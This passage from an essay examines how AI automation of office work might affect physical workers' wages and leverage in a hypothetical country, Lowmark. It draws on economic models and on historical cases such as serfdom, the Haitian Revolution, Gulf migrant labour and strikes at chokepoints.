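| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.22 | 33% |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 4.33 | 1.04 | 24% |

When the two kinds of work are complements, abundant AI more than triples the physical wage. The wage loses only part of that gain when the office workers move into physical work. With P at 1, the wage is 1.96 when C reaches 100, and it can never exceed 2 however much AI is added, because extra plans are of little use without people to carry them out.

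Physical workers do worse in the fourth row, where AI does exactly as much cognitive work as the clerks did, but more cheaply, and the clerks all take physical jobs. The physical wage falls by more than half. In this model, whatever the elasticity, the physical wage rises only if cognitive work grows by a larger factor than physical work. Physical workers are therefore worse off with AI that is just good enough to replace office workers than with AI that does ten times as much cognitive work.

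At an elasticity of 2, the wage still doubles, but the physical share of output falls from 50 to 24 per cent. Physical workers become richer, but the economy depends on them less. If half of them went on strike, output would fall by 14 per cent, compared with 27 per cent before AI. At an elasticity of 0.5, the same strike would reduce output by 48 per cent, compared with 33 per cent before AI. AI can therefore raise physical workers' pay whether it strengthens or weakens their threat to strike.

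### Land, machines, owners and robots

The model leaves out the machines that physical workers use. A former clerk can't dig a cable trench without a digger, and Lowmark's stock of diggers won't double just because its workforce does. Suppose physical output is the square root of the number of workers multiplied by the number of machines, and the number of machines stays at 1. Doubling the workforce cuts the physical wage by 34 per cent when C is 10, compared with 16 per cent in the simple model. Workers would therefore gain if companies invested in tools and vehicles as well as AI.

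Limited land and minerals could do more lasting harm because their supply is hard to increase. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) simulate an economy in which only people can ever do some tasks. If nothing limits how many machines can be built, wages keep rising. But if a fixed resource accounts for 10 per cent of production, wages peak after about ten years, and after 25 years labour is no longer scarcer than capital. The fixed resource limits how much new capital is worth building, so automation eventually outpaces investment.

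The simple model also doesn't specify who owns the AI. Payments for cognitive work go to the AI's owners, who could be a few shareholders or all of Lowmark's citizens. When C is 10, the owners receive 9 per cent of output if the two kinds of work are complements and 76 per cent if they are substitutes. Drivers and electricians with shares in AI companies would get some of this on top of their wages.

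Finally, capable robots would add to P, much as the former clerks do, but they could multiply faster and would not strike.

### What happens when office workers need new jobs

Korinek and Suh's main model divides all work, including physical work, into very small tasks and ranks them on a single scale by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Walking over uneven ground ranks high, even though people find it easy. As machines take over the tasks that need less computing, workers move to the tasks that remain.

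In Korinek and Suh's model, wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. Automation lowers wages by crowding people into fewer tasks, while investment raises them by providing more machines for the automated tasks, which makes the remaining human tasks relatively scarce. Labour loses its scarcity when the fraction of tasks that machines can do reaches K/(K + L), where K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, that happens at 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

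The change can be abrupt. In one of their examples, wages rise until machines can do about 80 per cent of tasks. Soon afterwards they start to fall, by about 85 per cent in total, even though people are still essential for the remaining tasks. An electrician whose pay had risen every year would have no reason to expect the fall.

Kulveit and colleagues based their graph of the wage crash on Korinek and Suh's simulations. It most resembles the simulation in which AI can do every task after 20 years. Doing every task would take capable robots, so that simulation can't show what would happen in Lowmark.

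Another of their simulations is closer to this case. A burst of progress automates a large share of tasks within a few years, for example because AI takes over cognitive jobs, but a long tail of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse here too. There aren't yet enough machines to do all the tasks they could do, so some people keep doing those tasks for no more than it would cost to use a machine. Around the ninth year, investment has provided enough machines, labour becomes scarce again and wages recover.

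If Lowmark followed this path, its physical workers would be in their weakest position soon after AI took over office work. With a two-year automation gap, robots would arrive before wages recovered, but a twenty-year gap would give workers about eleven years of rising wages in which to bargain. The nine-year delay comes from the values Korinek and Suh chose for savings, technology and the speed of automation, so it isn't a forecast.

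The collapse also depends on how easily people can change jobs. In the main model, every worker can do every remaining task, so a bank clerk could immediately start repairing power lines. When Korinek and Suh allow for differences in skill, workers with skills that machines can't match earn more and more, but this group shrinks, and most people's wages fall to what it would cost to have a machine do their work. Lowmark's qualified electricians might therefore do well while its warehouse workers competed with thousands of former clerks. AI guidance that let clerks do more of an electrician's job would reduce the electricians' advantage.

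### When better plans stop helping

*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) separates physical from cognitive work. Konrad Kording is a neuroscientist and Ioana Marinescu is a labour economist. In *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, they write that they spent a year trying to understand why their fields had such different expectations of AI.

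They divide production into an intelligence sector, where people can do the work remotely, and a physical sector, where someone has to be present. The physical sector includes surgeons, classroom teachers and lawyers who argue in court, as well as builders and drivers. By this definition, the people who might gain leverage from AI include more than manual workers.

AI can replace people throughout the intelligence sector, but Kording and Marinescu assume that replacing them in the physical sector is much harder. They also assume the two sectors are complements. Better planning can reduce wasted trips by delivery lorries, for instance, but even with a perfect plan, the lorries can't deliver more than they can carry. Kording and Marinescu call this limit "intelligence saturation."

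In their baseline simulation, the common wage first rises and then falls as AI takes over more of the intelligence sector. At first, growing output raises the wage more than workers crowding into the physical sector lowers it, but later the crowding has the larger effect. Penn SP2's *The AI pay boost could peak sooner than you think, professor says* reports that Marinescu warned in Business Insider that wage growth may slow once AI has automated about a third of cognitive tasks.

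Wages need not fall, even though workers keep moving into physical jobs. If the amount of AI doubles every six months while it takes over the intelligence sector, wages rise throughout and eventually level off. If it doubles every two years and the sectors are substitutes, wages rise and then fall. This agrees with the simple model, in which workers gain when AI adds far more cognitive work than the displaced office workers did.

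Kording and Marinescu conclude that wages will crash as AI finishes taking over cognitive work only if its output can substitute for physical goods and services. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages crash even though tasks are complements, because machines are in short supply. People who agree that software can't replace a plumber can therefore still disagree about what will happen to the plumber's pay.

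Kording and Marinescu's numbers are mostly illustrative. For the elasticity between the sectors, they borrow an estimate of how easily manufacturers can substitute machines for workers. That estimate may be a poor guide to how readily people would replace a teacher with an online lesson or a train journey with a video call. Technology could also raise the elasticity over time by turning more physical services into virtual ones.

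They suggest that governments could protect wages by slowing automation, encouraging investment in physical capital and taxing virtual substitutes for goods and in-person services. Lowmark's teachers might welcome a tax on AI tutors, but parents who couldn't afford a human tutor probably wouldn't.

### The last task that needs a person

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assume a stronger form of complementarity in which every task is essential, so no amount of progress on other tasks can make up for one that improves slowly. They call these slow tasks weak links. If an economy had unlimited output of every task but one, its total output would equal the output of that one task. Their framework doesn't distinguish physical tasks from cognitive ones, but if robots lag behind software, many of the last weak links will be physical.

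The idea builds on Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Suppose that repairing a substation takes ten steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of success, and that one failure ruins the job. The whole repair succeeds about 35 per cent of the time. If AI makes nine of the steps perfect, the repair succeeds 90 per cent of the time and can fail only at the tenth step, which an electrician does. Each percentage point she adds to her own success rate then raises the chance of a successful repair by a full point, instead of about 0.4 points. A careful electrician is therefore worth more to her employer, who also loses more if she leaves.

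Jones and Tonetti use American data to estimate how much automation has contributed to growth. They find that machines' productivity at individual tasks has risen at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, the private business sector would have lost 87 per cent of its later productivity growth (the growth that extra workers and machines don't explain). Most of the benefit therefore came from automating more tasks, because the tasks that people still did soon limited the gains from improving existing machines.

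In a simulation where this pattern continues, annual growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, but only after machines take over the last weak links. Until then, those tasks limit output across the economy, so the people doing them should be able to charge more for their work.

The estimates are fragile. Jones and Tonetti mark the paper as preliminary and call their measure of automation "heroic" because they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks machines had taken over each year. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, says weak links largely explain why economists expect so much less growth than AI researchers do. An AI researcher who expects software to find ways around a bottleneck would expect it to give physical workers less lasting leverage.

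Weak links also make an economy easier to damage. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that they may speed up the risks from AI while slowing its benefits, because breaking a single link can do great damage. His example is someone using AI to hack the financial system or a virology lab. Physical workers who stop doing an essential task could cause similar damage, which gives employers reason both to listen to them and to find ways to do without them.

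### A premium that ends

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that employers eventually succeed. He imagines AI that, given enough computing power, can do all economically valuable work, including physical work by controlling machines. He separates bottleneck work, without which growth would stall, from supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality. His examples of bottlenecks include producing energy, maintaining infrastructure, delivering goods and policing, all of which people still do in Lowmark.

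Restrepo argues that if computing power keeps growing, people can't specialise in these bottlenecks indefinitely while AI does everything else. The work done by AI would expand while the work done by people stayed roughly fixed, so it would eventually be worth using some of the computing power on the human tasks too. On his assumptions, AI ends up contributing to every bottleneck, and only supplementary work can remain exclusively human.

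People can still earn a living in this economy, but they can earn no more than it would cost to do their work by computer. Suppose replacing an hour of an electrician's work takes $30 of computing and energy. Competition between employers would then push her wage to about $30 an hour, whether or not a computer ever did her job. Her wage would no longer rise with national output, and labour's share of income would approach zero as computing power grew.

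Before that, workers who do bottleneck tasks that AI can't yet do may earn far more. How this premium ends depends on what holds automation back. If computing power is scarce, wages adjust smoothly as it becomes abundant. If the obstacle is a missing algorithm, the premium can disappear suddenly when someone discovers it. In that case, Lowmark's electricians could be among the best-paid people in the country one year and lose most of their advantage the next.

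Restrepo is more optimistic about total wages than Korinek and Suh. He argues that they can't end up lower than before AI, because workers could always set up a zone without it and produce what they used to. He acknowledges that the argument fails if workers would have to compete with AI companies for land or energy, though he expects AI to help expand the supply of both. The argument also covers only total wages, which could rise while former clerks earned less and electricians earned more.

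His conclusions about physical work follow from his assumption that computers can control machines to do it. If the machines remain expensive or clumsy, the premium could last for decades. His model is therefore most useful for describing what Lowmark's workers would lose when the automation gap ends, but it can't be used to predict when that will happen.

### Early effects of AI on work

Kording and Marinescu review early evidence on AI and work. Usage records for Claude and Microsoft's Copilot show less use in physical occupations such as transport, food preparation and healthcare support. A Danish study from 2025 found that firms' adoption of chatbots had no effect on employment and saved users about 3 per cent of their time. In an American survey from late 2024, users of generative AI reported saving 5.4 per cent of their time, or 1.4 per cent across the whole workforce.

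These studies suggest that early chatbots had neither made cognitive work abundant enough to raise the value of physical work much nor displaced enough office workers to crowd the trades. But people mostly used the chatbots to help with their own jobs, which is very different from AI running an office by itself. The results are therefore weak evidence about what more capable systems would do.

In Kording and Marinescu's model, automation can't push wages down unless the share of people working in the intelligence sector shrinks. Statisticians could look for this shift as a sign that crowding has begun, before wages fell. They would need to rule out other causes, because people may also leave office work for reasons unrelated to AI.

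Pay in a single trade is harder to interpret. Electricians might earn more because firms need them to wire data centres, because many are retiring, or because cheap planning has made their work more productive. Only the last of these is the effect in the model. A boom in data centres could raise electricians' wages for a few years and then end, leaving behind the computing power and more trained electricians. Vacancies and pay in trades that have little to do with building AI, such as household plumbing, would be clearer evidence.

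### A high wage and a say in decisions

When cognitive and physical work are complements, physical workers receive 91 per cent of Lowmark's income. Their spending would then still determine most of what is produced, but former clerks who had found no other work would have little to spend.

If cognitive and physical work are substitutes, physical workers earn twice as much as before, but their share of total income falls to 24 per cent. The owners of the AI then make most spending decisions, or the AI does if the owners stop paying attention. Physical workers lose relative power, but many might not object because they can buy more than ever.

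Earning even 91 per cent of income doesn't let workers decide how software runs the grid or what goes into the next law. An employer that badly needs electricians can offer them $200 an hour without letting them see its plans. It may well prefer giving them a raise to giving them a veto over the software, because a raise costs a known amount and a veto could stop projects worth far more. AI could itself approve the raise. Scarce workers also get high pay only if they are free to leave, and employers have sometimes responded to labour shortages with force.

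Workers could instead ask for some control over the pace of automation. Korinek and Suh simulate a government that can slow automation to maximise wage growth. It does nothing for the first 14 years and then holds AI back, and wages keep growing instead of collapsing. The lost output is small at first but eventually amounts to almost everything the economy could have produced.

Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but that in the world he describes "we would not be missed." Lowmark's physical workers would be missed, so their employers have strong reasons to pay them well and to spend some of the profits on ending their dependence on them.

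## Essential workers who had little power

A landowner short of labourers can raise pay or automate faster, but he can also forbid workers to leave. Owners of sugar plantations depended on enslaved people every day and often worked them to death, which is hard to reconcile with Duvenaud's remark that life can only get so bad when you're needed. Whether being needed gives workers influence depends on what else they have.

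### Why scarce labour can lead to serfdom

Serfs were peasants whom the law tied to a lord's estate and obliged to work for him. Russian peasants were free before 1550, but a century later they were serfs. *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (Domar, 1970) revived an old explanation for this change. Moscow was almost constantly at war and couldn't pay its soldiers from taxes, so it gave them land instead. But the land earned the soldiers nothing without peasants to work it, and peasants were leaving for newly conquered territory along the Volga.

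Suppose a family can grow 100 sacks of grain on empty land. A landowner who wants the family to work for him has to leave it with about 100 sacks, or it will farm the empty land instead. If the government forbids the family to move, he only has to leave it enough to live on. If that is 50 sacks, he keeps the other 50. Domar thought Russia was roughly like this, where serfs survived while working for themselves half the time or less.

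He concluded that any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can exist together, but never all three. Peasants were worth owning because they were scarce. Once a population had grown so large that free workers earned barely enough to live on, landlords would gain little from tying them down, and the serfs would become free "provided they stay poor." In Lowmark, competition from former clerks might push warehouse workers' pay down that far. Employers would most want to tie down the electricians.

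The higher productivity of free workers doesn't guarantee their freedom either. Suppose a free worker produces 150 and earns 90, while a slave produces 100 and costs 30 to keep. Freeing the slave would raise output by 50 but cost the owner 60 more, so an owner who cares about his own share of the output refuses. *The Market and the Jungle* (2026) uses a different model to explain how forced labour can persist even though markets are more efficient. This weakens the argument that institutions look after the people they depend on because healthy, willing workers produce more.

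Domar admitted that plentiful land wasn't enough to cause serfdom. The northern United States also had plentiful land but became a country of family farms. Landowners also needed a government that would stop peasants from leaving, and his model doesn't explain why some governments did this and others didn't.

### Europe after the Black Death

The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people in the mid-14th century. It left land plentiful and workers scarce, so Domar's hypothesis implies that landlords should have tightened their control. But in England, serfdom declined and eventually disappeared. East of the river Elbe, in what is now eastern Germany and Poland, lords imposed serfdom on peasants who had been among the freest in Europe. Domar wrote that his hypothesis was "of little value" in explaining what followed the plague.

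Robert Brenner's 1976 essay *Agrarian class structure and economic development in pre-industrial Europe* attributes the difference to the balance of power between lords and peasants. English lords tried to exploit the shortage too. They charged peasants impossible fees for permission to leave, passed laws to hold down wages and in some places raised rents. By 1400 they had failed, and revolt and flight kept weakening serfdom for another century. In Catalonia, peasants raised armies and won their freedom in a 1486 settlement, after decades in which it looked as if the lords might win.

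Brenner thought western peasants succeeded because their villages were better organised. In western Germany, villagers had long managed shared pasture and crop rotation together and defended these arrangements against their lords. In many villages they replaced the lord's mayor with magistrates they elected, and made the lords recognise their rights in written charters. East of the Elbe, lords had organised the original settlement. Villages there were smaller, generally had no common land and tended to have a single lord, whose mayor stayed in charge.

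Most of the great peasant revolts failed, even in the west. Brenner gives more credit to stubborn resistance, village by village, which built the institutions that peasants later relied on. If he is right, workers who start organising only when a crisis arrives may be too late.

The comparison between east and west isn't a clean experiment, because the plague hit the more urbanised west harder, as *Labour and Forced Labour in Early Modern History (ca. 1500–1800)* notes. Historians have also argued that western serfs could escape to towns. Brenner doubted that towns mattered so much, because they rarely held more than a tenth of a region's people and guilds often kept newcomers out of the better trades.

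Domar suggested that English serfdom also failed to return because landowners disagreed about whether peasants should be free to move. Those who had lost most of their peasants wanted free movement so that they could attract workers from their neighbours. Russia's richest landowners had also favoured free movement, until Ivan the Terrible and a civil war reduced their power. Peasants could therefore benefit from competition between lords even where their own villages were weak.

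English peasants also turned their temporary advantage into rights. According to *A Model of Enclosures* (2023), they gained rights to inherit their land, protection from eviction and limits on rent increases as serfdom declined. Landlords kept challenging these rights, and how secure the rights were depended partly on local politics. But a limit on rent still protected tenants after the population had recovered, whereas high wages might have disappeared once the labor shortage ended.

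### When scarcity leads to coercion

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, developed a model in which a shortage of workers can either increase or reduce coercion. They call the employer's means of coercion "guns", but they include guards, friendly courts and the confiscation of identity papers. The model works in three steps:

1. The employer pays for an amount of coercion, g. He offers the worker a reward if her work succeeds and threatens a punishment if it fails.
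2. She accepts or runs away. If she runs, she gets her outside option, U, minus the harm g that he can do to her as she leaves.
3. If she accepts, she chooses her effort, a, which is the probability that the work succeeds.

Coercion makes running away less attractive, so the employer can offer a smaller reward for success. Each extra unit of coercion, g, lets him cut the reward by one unit, but he saves that unit only when the work succeeds, which happens with probability a. He therefore adds coercion until the cost of another unit equals a, his expected saving. People who work harder succeed more often, so he gains more by coercing them.

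In the model, an employer uses less force on a worker who has somewhere better to go. Getting effort from such a worker costs more, so the employer settles for less of it, and coercion then saves him less money.

The amount of coercion depends on the gap between what successful work is worth and what the worker could get elsewhere. A labour shortage widens this gap by reducing output and so raising its price, but it also narrows the gap by raising wages in free jobs. Whether coercion rises or falls depends on which effect is larger.

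The table uses invented values. Effort a costs the worker −10[a + ln(1 − a)], and coercion g costs the employer g²/20, so he always chooses g = 10a.

| | Value of successful work | Outside option, U | Gap | Coercion, g | Worker's welfare, U − g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shortage | 13 | 1 | 12 | 5.0 | −4.0 |
| Shortage with good alternatives | 14 | 5 | 9 | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| Shortage with poor alternatives | 19 | 1 | 18 | 6.0 | −5.0 |

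Acemoglu and Wolitzky think western Europe after the plague may have resembled the second row, because workers had better places to go. Eastern Europe was closer to the third row, where towns were weak and western buyers wanted grain. Workers become more valuable to their employer in both rows, but they become better off only in the second.

The outside option, U, also depends on how other employers behave, so workers gain little from being able to leave if other employers are just as coercive. Let γ be the probability that a runaway ends up with another coercive employer, and G the usual amount of coercion. Then U is the wage in free jobs minus Gγ/(1 − γ). If half of all runaways end up with another coercive employer, U is G below the wage in free jobs. If four in five do, it is 4G below.

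Evidence from Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic, supports Domar within a single country. In *Labour scarcity and labour coercion*, Klein and Ogilvie (2018) used 1757 data on more than 11,000 villages and found that lords demanded more forced labour where land was plentiful relative to people. In most villages, 10 per cent more land per household went with about 2 to 3.4 per cent more forced labour done without animals, and 5 to 10 per cent more done with them. Animals were harder to hide, so lords could more easily tell when serfs were using them for themselves.

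Nearby towns made almost no difference to how much lords coerced their serfs. Bohemian towns were small, and they restricted rural crafts that competed with their own citizens. But Klein and Ogilvie did find a limit to coercion in the emptiest villages, where serfs needed nearly all their labour to stay alive. After the Thirty Years War, lords temporarily excused some of these villages from forced labour.

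Every village was under the same state, so the study can't explain why Bohemia had serfdom at all. It fits Brenner's argument if politics determines whether employers can use force, and scarcity then affects how much they use.

### Slavery and the Haitian Revolution

Whole economies depended on the work of enslaved people in the Americas. By 1860, cotton made up more than 60 per cent of US exports, according to The American Yawp's *The Cotton Revolution*, and enslaved people grew most of it. The American Prospect reports that they also made up 55.1 per cent of Mississippi's population and 57.2 per cent of South Carolina's. They could not vote or legally leave, and armed patrols hunted those who fled.

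The French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, depended on slavery even more. *The Haitian Revolution, 1791–1804* reports that the colony had about 500,000 enslaved people and 40,000 whites, and produced some 40 per cent of the world's sugar and perhaps half its coffee. Country Studies puts the coffee share at 60 per cent and says the colony accounted for about 40 per cent of France's foreign trade.

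Planters in Saint-Domingue needed enslaved workers, but they could treat them so badly because they could buy others to replace those who died. Slave traders brought more than 800,000 Africans to the colony between 1651 and 1791, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Slave uprising in Saint Domingue 1791*. Yet only about half a million enslaved people were alive there in 1791, including those born in the colony.

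In August 1791 the enslaved people of Saint-Domingue's northern plains rose up, and by 1804 they and their allies had defeated France and founded an independent state. Their success was exceptional among slave revolts. The size of the enslaved majority doesn't fully explain it, since Jamaica's population was also about nine-tenths enslaved and its revolts failed. In Saint-Domingue, the French Revolution had set whites against one another and against free people of colour, many of whom owned property and had military experience. Spain and Britain then joined the fighting, and Spain supplied the rebels.

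French officials in Saint-Domingue declared the slaves free in 1793, when they badly needed soldiers to hold the colony, and the government in Paris abolished slavery in all its colonies the following year. The rebels had helped to force this by burning plantations for two years, so their economic importance mattered. But France had depended on their labour for a century without offering them freedom, and it gave way when they had weapons and could fight for another power.

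Plantation workers were still coerced after they were freed. Toussaint Louverture, the former slave who came to rule the colony, used soldiers to keep them on the plantations because he needed exports to pay for his army. He paid them a share of the crop and did not restore slavery, but he too responded to the need for labour by restricting workers' right to leave.

In the United States, escape from slavery became far easier when the Union army marched into the South during the Civil War. Hundreds of thousands of enslaved people fled to its lines, which deprived the Confederacy of workers, and about 180,000 Black men served in the Union forces. Enslaved people's labour had been just as essential before the war, but few of them had been able to reach safety or get a rifle.

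### Migrant workers in the Gulf

Qatar and the United Arab Emirates show that a modern state can depend on people without giving them much influence. Foreigners make up close to nine-tenths of each country's population and an even larger share of the people who do its physical work. They build the towers, drive the taxis, clean the houses and guard the shopping centres. They can't vote, and very few become citizens.

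Under the sponsorship (*kafala*) system, a migrant's right to live in the country depends on an employer. Until Qatar changed its rules between 2018 and 2020, most workers there needed their employer's permission to take another job, and many needed it to leave the country. Many employers also illegally kept their workers' passports, a modern example of the confiscated papers on Acemoglu and Wolitzky's list.

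Debt can also keep people in a job, even if their employer doesn't lock them in. Suppose a builder borrows $1,500 to pay a recruiter and can repay $125 a month from his wages. If he goes home after six months, he still owes $750 and has lost the job that was paying off the loan.

The state also restricts organisation. The Emirates ban trade unions, and Qatar doesn't let migrants form them. Construction workers have gone on strike in both countries anyway, and the authorities have arrested and deported some of them. Employers can also recruit replacements from a very large pool of poor workers abroad. As at Lowmark's depot, this means more people have to stop work before a strike has an effect, and in the Gulf each of them would risk deportation.

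Qatar later introduced a minimum wage and let most workers change jobs without their employer's consent. These reforms followed years of pressure from foreign unions, journalists and the International Labour Organization, who got more attention after Qatar was chosen to host the 2022 football World Cup. The campaign had leverage because Qatar couldn't hold the tournament without the stadiums the workers were building. But people outside the country, whom Qatar couldn't deport, did much of the bargaining. Workers and rights groups have continued to report unpaid wages and employers who punish people for trying to leave.

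Oil had already freed Gulf rulers from depending on taxpayers. They could also recruit workers from poorer countries and have police deport strikers, so they didn't need robots to avoid depending on any particular workers. Lowmark's drivers and electricians are citizens, so its government couldn't deport them. But it could reduce their leverage by starting to replace them with migrants on temporary visas, long before any machine could do their jobs.

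### Essential workers in the pandemic

In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, governments told most people to stay at home and drew up lists of workers who had to keep going to work. These included nurses, bus drivers, supermarket staff, meat packers and warehouse workers. The lists were a rare official record of whose physical work a country couldn't do without. Many of the people on them were poorly paid.

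Some essential workers got a raise during the pandemic. Amazon paid its American warehouse workers an extra $2 an hour from the middle of March until the end of May, or about $880 in total for someone working 40 hours a week. The starting wage then returned to $15, though the virus was still spreading, and the company later paid full-time staff a one-off bonus of $500. In Britain, people stood on their doorsteps every week to applaud health workers. A year later the government proposed to raise most of those workers' pay by 1 per cent, and after an outcry it gave them 3 per cent.

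An American law of March 2020 gave many employees two weeks of paid sick leave, but it excluded private companies with 500 or more workers, including the big supermarket and meat companies. When outbreaks closed several meat plants in April, President Trump signed an order meant to keep such plants open. A congressional committee later counted at least 269 deaths from Covid-19 among workers at five large meat companies in the first year of the pandemic. Because the plants were so important to the food supply, the government put more pressure on their workers to turn up.

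Unlike serfs, these workers could legally resign, but Americans who quit generally couldn't claim unemployment benefits. About one in ten American employees belonged to a union. Many essential jobs required little training, and millions of people had just lost work in restaurants and hotels.

Pay at the bottom of the American labour market rose much faster in 2021 and 2022, when businesses reopened and record numbers of people left their jobs for better ones. Stocking shelves was no more essential than in April 2020, but shelf stackers now had other job offers. Government payments, lower immigration and strong consumer demand also contributed, and inflation offset part of the gain. Even so, the timing suggests that being able to leave for another job helped these workers more than being essential did.

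### What the powerless lacked

Five conditions help explain why some of these workers gained power and others didn't. The entries below are rough judgements, since each covers many places and several years.

| Workers | Could leave? | Organised? | Legal rights | Hard to replace? | Main armed force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English peasants after the plague | Often, despite the law | In villages | Growing | Yes | Lords and the crown |
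| Peasants east of the Elbe | Less and less | Weakly | Shrinking | Yes | Lords |
| Slaves in Saint-Domingue | Rarely | Yes, by 1791 | Almost none | No, while slave ships came | Planters, then also rebels |
| Gulf migrants before the reforms | With permission | Illegally | Few | No | The state |
| American essential workers in 2020 | Yes, at a cost | Mostly not | Many, including the vote for citizens | Often not | The state |

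Whether essential workers gained power depended on more than one factor. Peasants east of the Elbe were hard to replace, but they still lost their freedom. American essential workers had legal rights but won little at first. Coal miners and dockers made lasting gains from their place in the economy, and they had both strong unions and jobs that others couldn't easily take over.

Employers' unity also matters, as the English landowners' quarrels suggest, and AI could increase it. If most of Lowmark's firms used the same few AI systems to hire and manage people, a driver who left one firm might be offered the same terms everywhere, or find that other firms knew why she had left. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, γ would rise. Competition law could prevent some of this, but only if a regulator could understand how the systems set pay.

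Lowmark's workers start with the legal right to leave their jobs, which most serfs and slaves never had. But democracies have restricted this right when they thought the work was important enough. From 1941, Britain required workers in essential industries to get an official's permission before leaving their jobs, though it also guaranteed their wages and made it harder to dismiss them. Lowmark's parliament could pass a similar law for electricians during a power shortage and keep renewing it. An AI could draft that law without intending any harm, since preventing blackouts is a reasonable aim.

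The right to leave also affects who benefits if AI makes physical workers far more productive. In an ordinary labour market, a more productive firm can often pay more. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, coerced workers are worse off with a more productive employer, because the employer gains more from extra effort. The last row of the table could therefore describe workers who had become more valuable because of AI but still had nowhere else to go.

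Headsets could strengthen the employer further. The model assumes that he can't dictate how hard people work. Acemoglu and Wolitzky point out that if he could, a better outside option would no longer reduce coercion. Software that recorded every movement would bring employers closer to that level of control. It could also make runaways easier to find, just as Bohemian lords found oxen easier to track than people.

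Skilled workers would be harder to coerce. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that force is less common in work that requires care and skills specific to one employer, because coerced workers have little reason to learn such skills and may damage the employer's equipment. A guard can make someone carry boxes faster, but he may not know whether an angry technician has tightened every bolt in a substation. An AI system that inspected each bolt through a camera would make the technician easier to coerce without replacing him.

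Organisation may be the hardest condition for Lowmark's workers to meet. Brenner's villagers had managed pasture together for generations before they needed to resist a lord. People who take individual instructions through an earpiece, on crews that change every day, would have much less practice at making decisions together. Votes and courts would still give them ways to resist that serfs lacked, provided elected politicians and judges could change what the software did.

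These cases are seriously limited as a guide to AI because their masters were all human. They relied on human overseers, patrols and soldiers, who often shared the masters' religion, nationality or race and expected to gain from their rule. Software has no such ties of its own, although it could act through owners and officials who have them.

Those enforcers were essential workers too, and they had the weapons. Egypt's sultans relied on the Mamluks, soldiers they had bought as slaves. The Mamluks took power in 1250 and ruled for more than 250 years.

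## Strikes and chokepoints after cognitive automation

The Mamluks could take power because they carried the weapons. Lowmark's electricians and crane drivers have no weapons, but some of them work at a chokepoint, a place in a supply network where a few people can stop a large flow. A strike there can do damage far out of proportion to the number of strikers unless someone has planned for it, and in Lowmark software would do that planning.

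### Where workers' power comes from

Wright (2000), in *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise*, distinguished structural power, which workers have because of their place in the economy, from associational power, which they get by organising in unions, parties or works councils. Silver (2003), in *Forces of Labor*, gave names to two kinds of structural power. Workers have marketplace bargaining power when employers can't easily replace them, for instance because their skills are rare or unemployment is low. They have workplace bargaining power when their stoppage halts other people's work.

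A change in technology can make workers easier to replace but also make their strikes more disruptive. The assembly line let car makers use people with little experience, but when one section stopped, everyone further along ran out of work. According to rs21, a British socialist group that summarises Silver's account, workers at General Motors relied on this in the strikes of 1936–37, when unemployment was high and few of them belonged to a union. The tactic still worked in 1998, when about 9,200 people struck at two of the company's plants in Flint, Michigan. Within weeks, nearly all its North American assembly plants had run short of parts, and more than 150,000 other workers had nothing to do.

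Cognitive automation could have equally mixed effects on drivers' power. Former clerks who retrain as drivers reduce the drivers' marketplace power, but software that ties every depot to a single schedule may increase their workplace power.

The clerks themselves have little of either, and they may never organise. An essay in The New Republic argues that AI eliminates the jobs of programmers and paralegals before they see themselves as workers with shared interests.

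The historian John Womack thinks unions should start from workers' position in production. Winant, a historian at the University of Chicago, notes that Womack treats associational power as secondary. He also doubts that ideas from factories and transport apply to work that uses less machinery. His doubt matters in Lowmark because many of its physical workers are carers and cleaners. A strike in a care home immediately harms the residents but doesn't stop work in any other industry.

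### Measuring a chokepoint

In *Positional Power and Propensity to Strike* (1983) and a related article, the Italian sociologist Luca Perrone tried to measure this kind of power by estimating how much a strike in one industry would disrupt the rest. He used the Italian government's input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other.

Suppose Lowmark's railways and its furniture makers each account for 3 per cent of national output. Households buy all the furniture, so a furniture strike cuts output by 3 per cent. But if industries that produce another 40 per cent can't operate without rail freight, a rail strike eventually cuts output by 43 per cent.

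Perrone found that workers in more disruptive positions earned somewhat more but were hardly more likely to strike, according to New Politics' *Labor Power and Strategy*. Their employers may have given in to the threat of a strike, in which case counting strikes is a poor way to find out who has power.

The tables record spending, which can understate how much an industry depends on an input. A hospital might spend 2 per cent of its budget on electricity and still be unable to open without it. The tables also cover whole industries, whereas an electrician may be able to stop factories in a dozen industries. *Structural Leverage at Work*, a paper presented in August 2026, addresses this second problem by combining American input-output tables with data on occupations.

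### Coal and oil

In *Carbon Democracy* (2011), the political theorist Timothy Mitchell applied similar reasoning to the history of democracy. He argued that coal gave workers a power they had lacked. Much of an industrial country's energy came from a few coalfields and travelled along a few railway lines and canals. Miners worked underground, where managers could rarely watch them, and had long made decisions for themselves. When miners, railwaymen and dockers struck together, they could cut off a country's energy. Mitchell thinks this helped them win the vote, legal protection for unions and the welfare state.

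Oil needs fewer workers than coal for the same amount of energy, and they work above ground under supervision. Pipelines and pumps do much of the work that railwaymen did in moving coal. Tankers can change course at sea, so a strike at one port may only send the oil to another. Mitchell argues that American planners encouraged western Europe to switch from coal to oil after the Second World War partly to weaken its miners.

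Strikers' power probably depends more on how many routes a fuel can take, and whether anything can replace it, than on whether it is coal or oil. Tsarist Russia mined a great deal of coal without becoming a democracy. In Iran, oil workers' strikes in late 1978 cut production from nearly 6 million barrels a day to less than 2 million and helped bring down the shah, who fled in January 1979.

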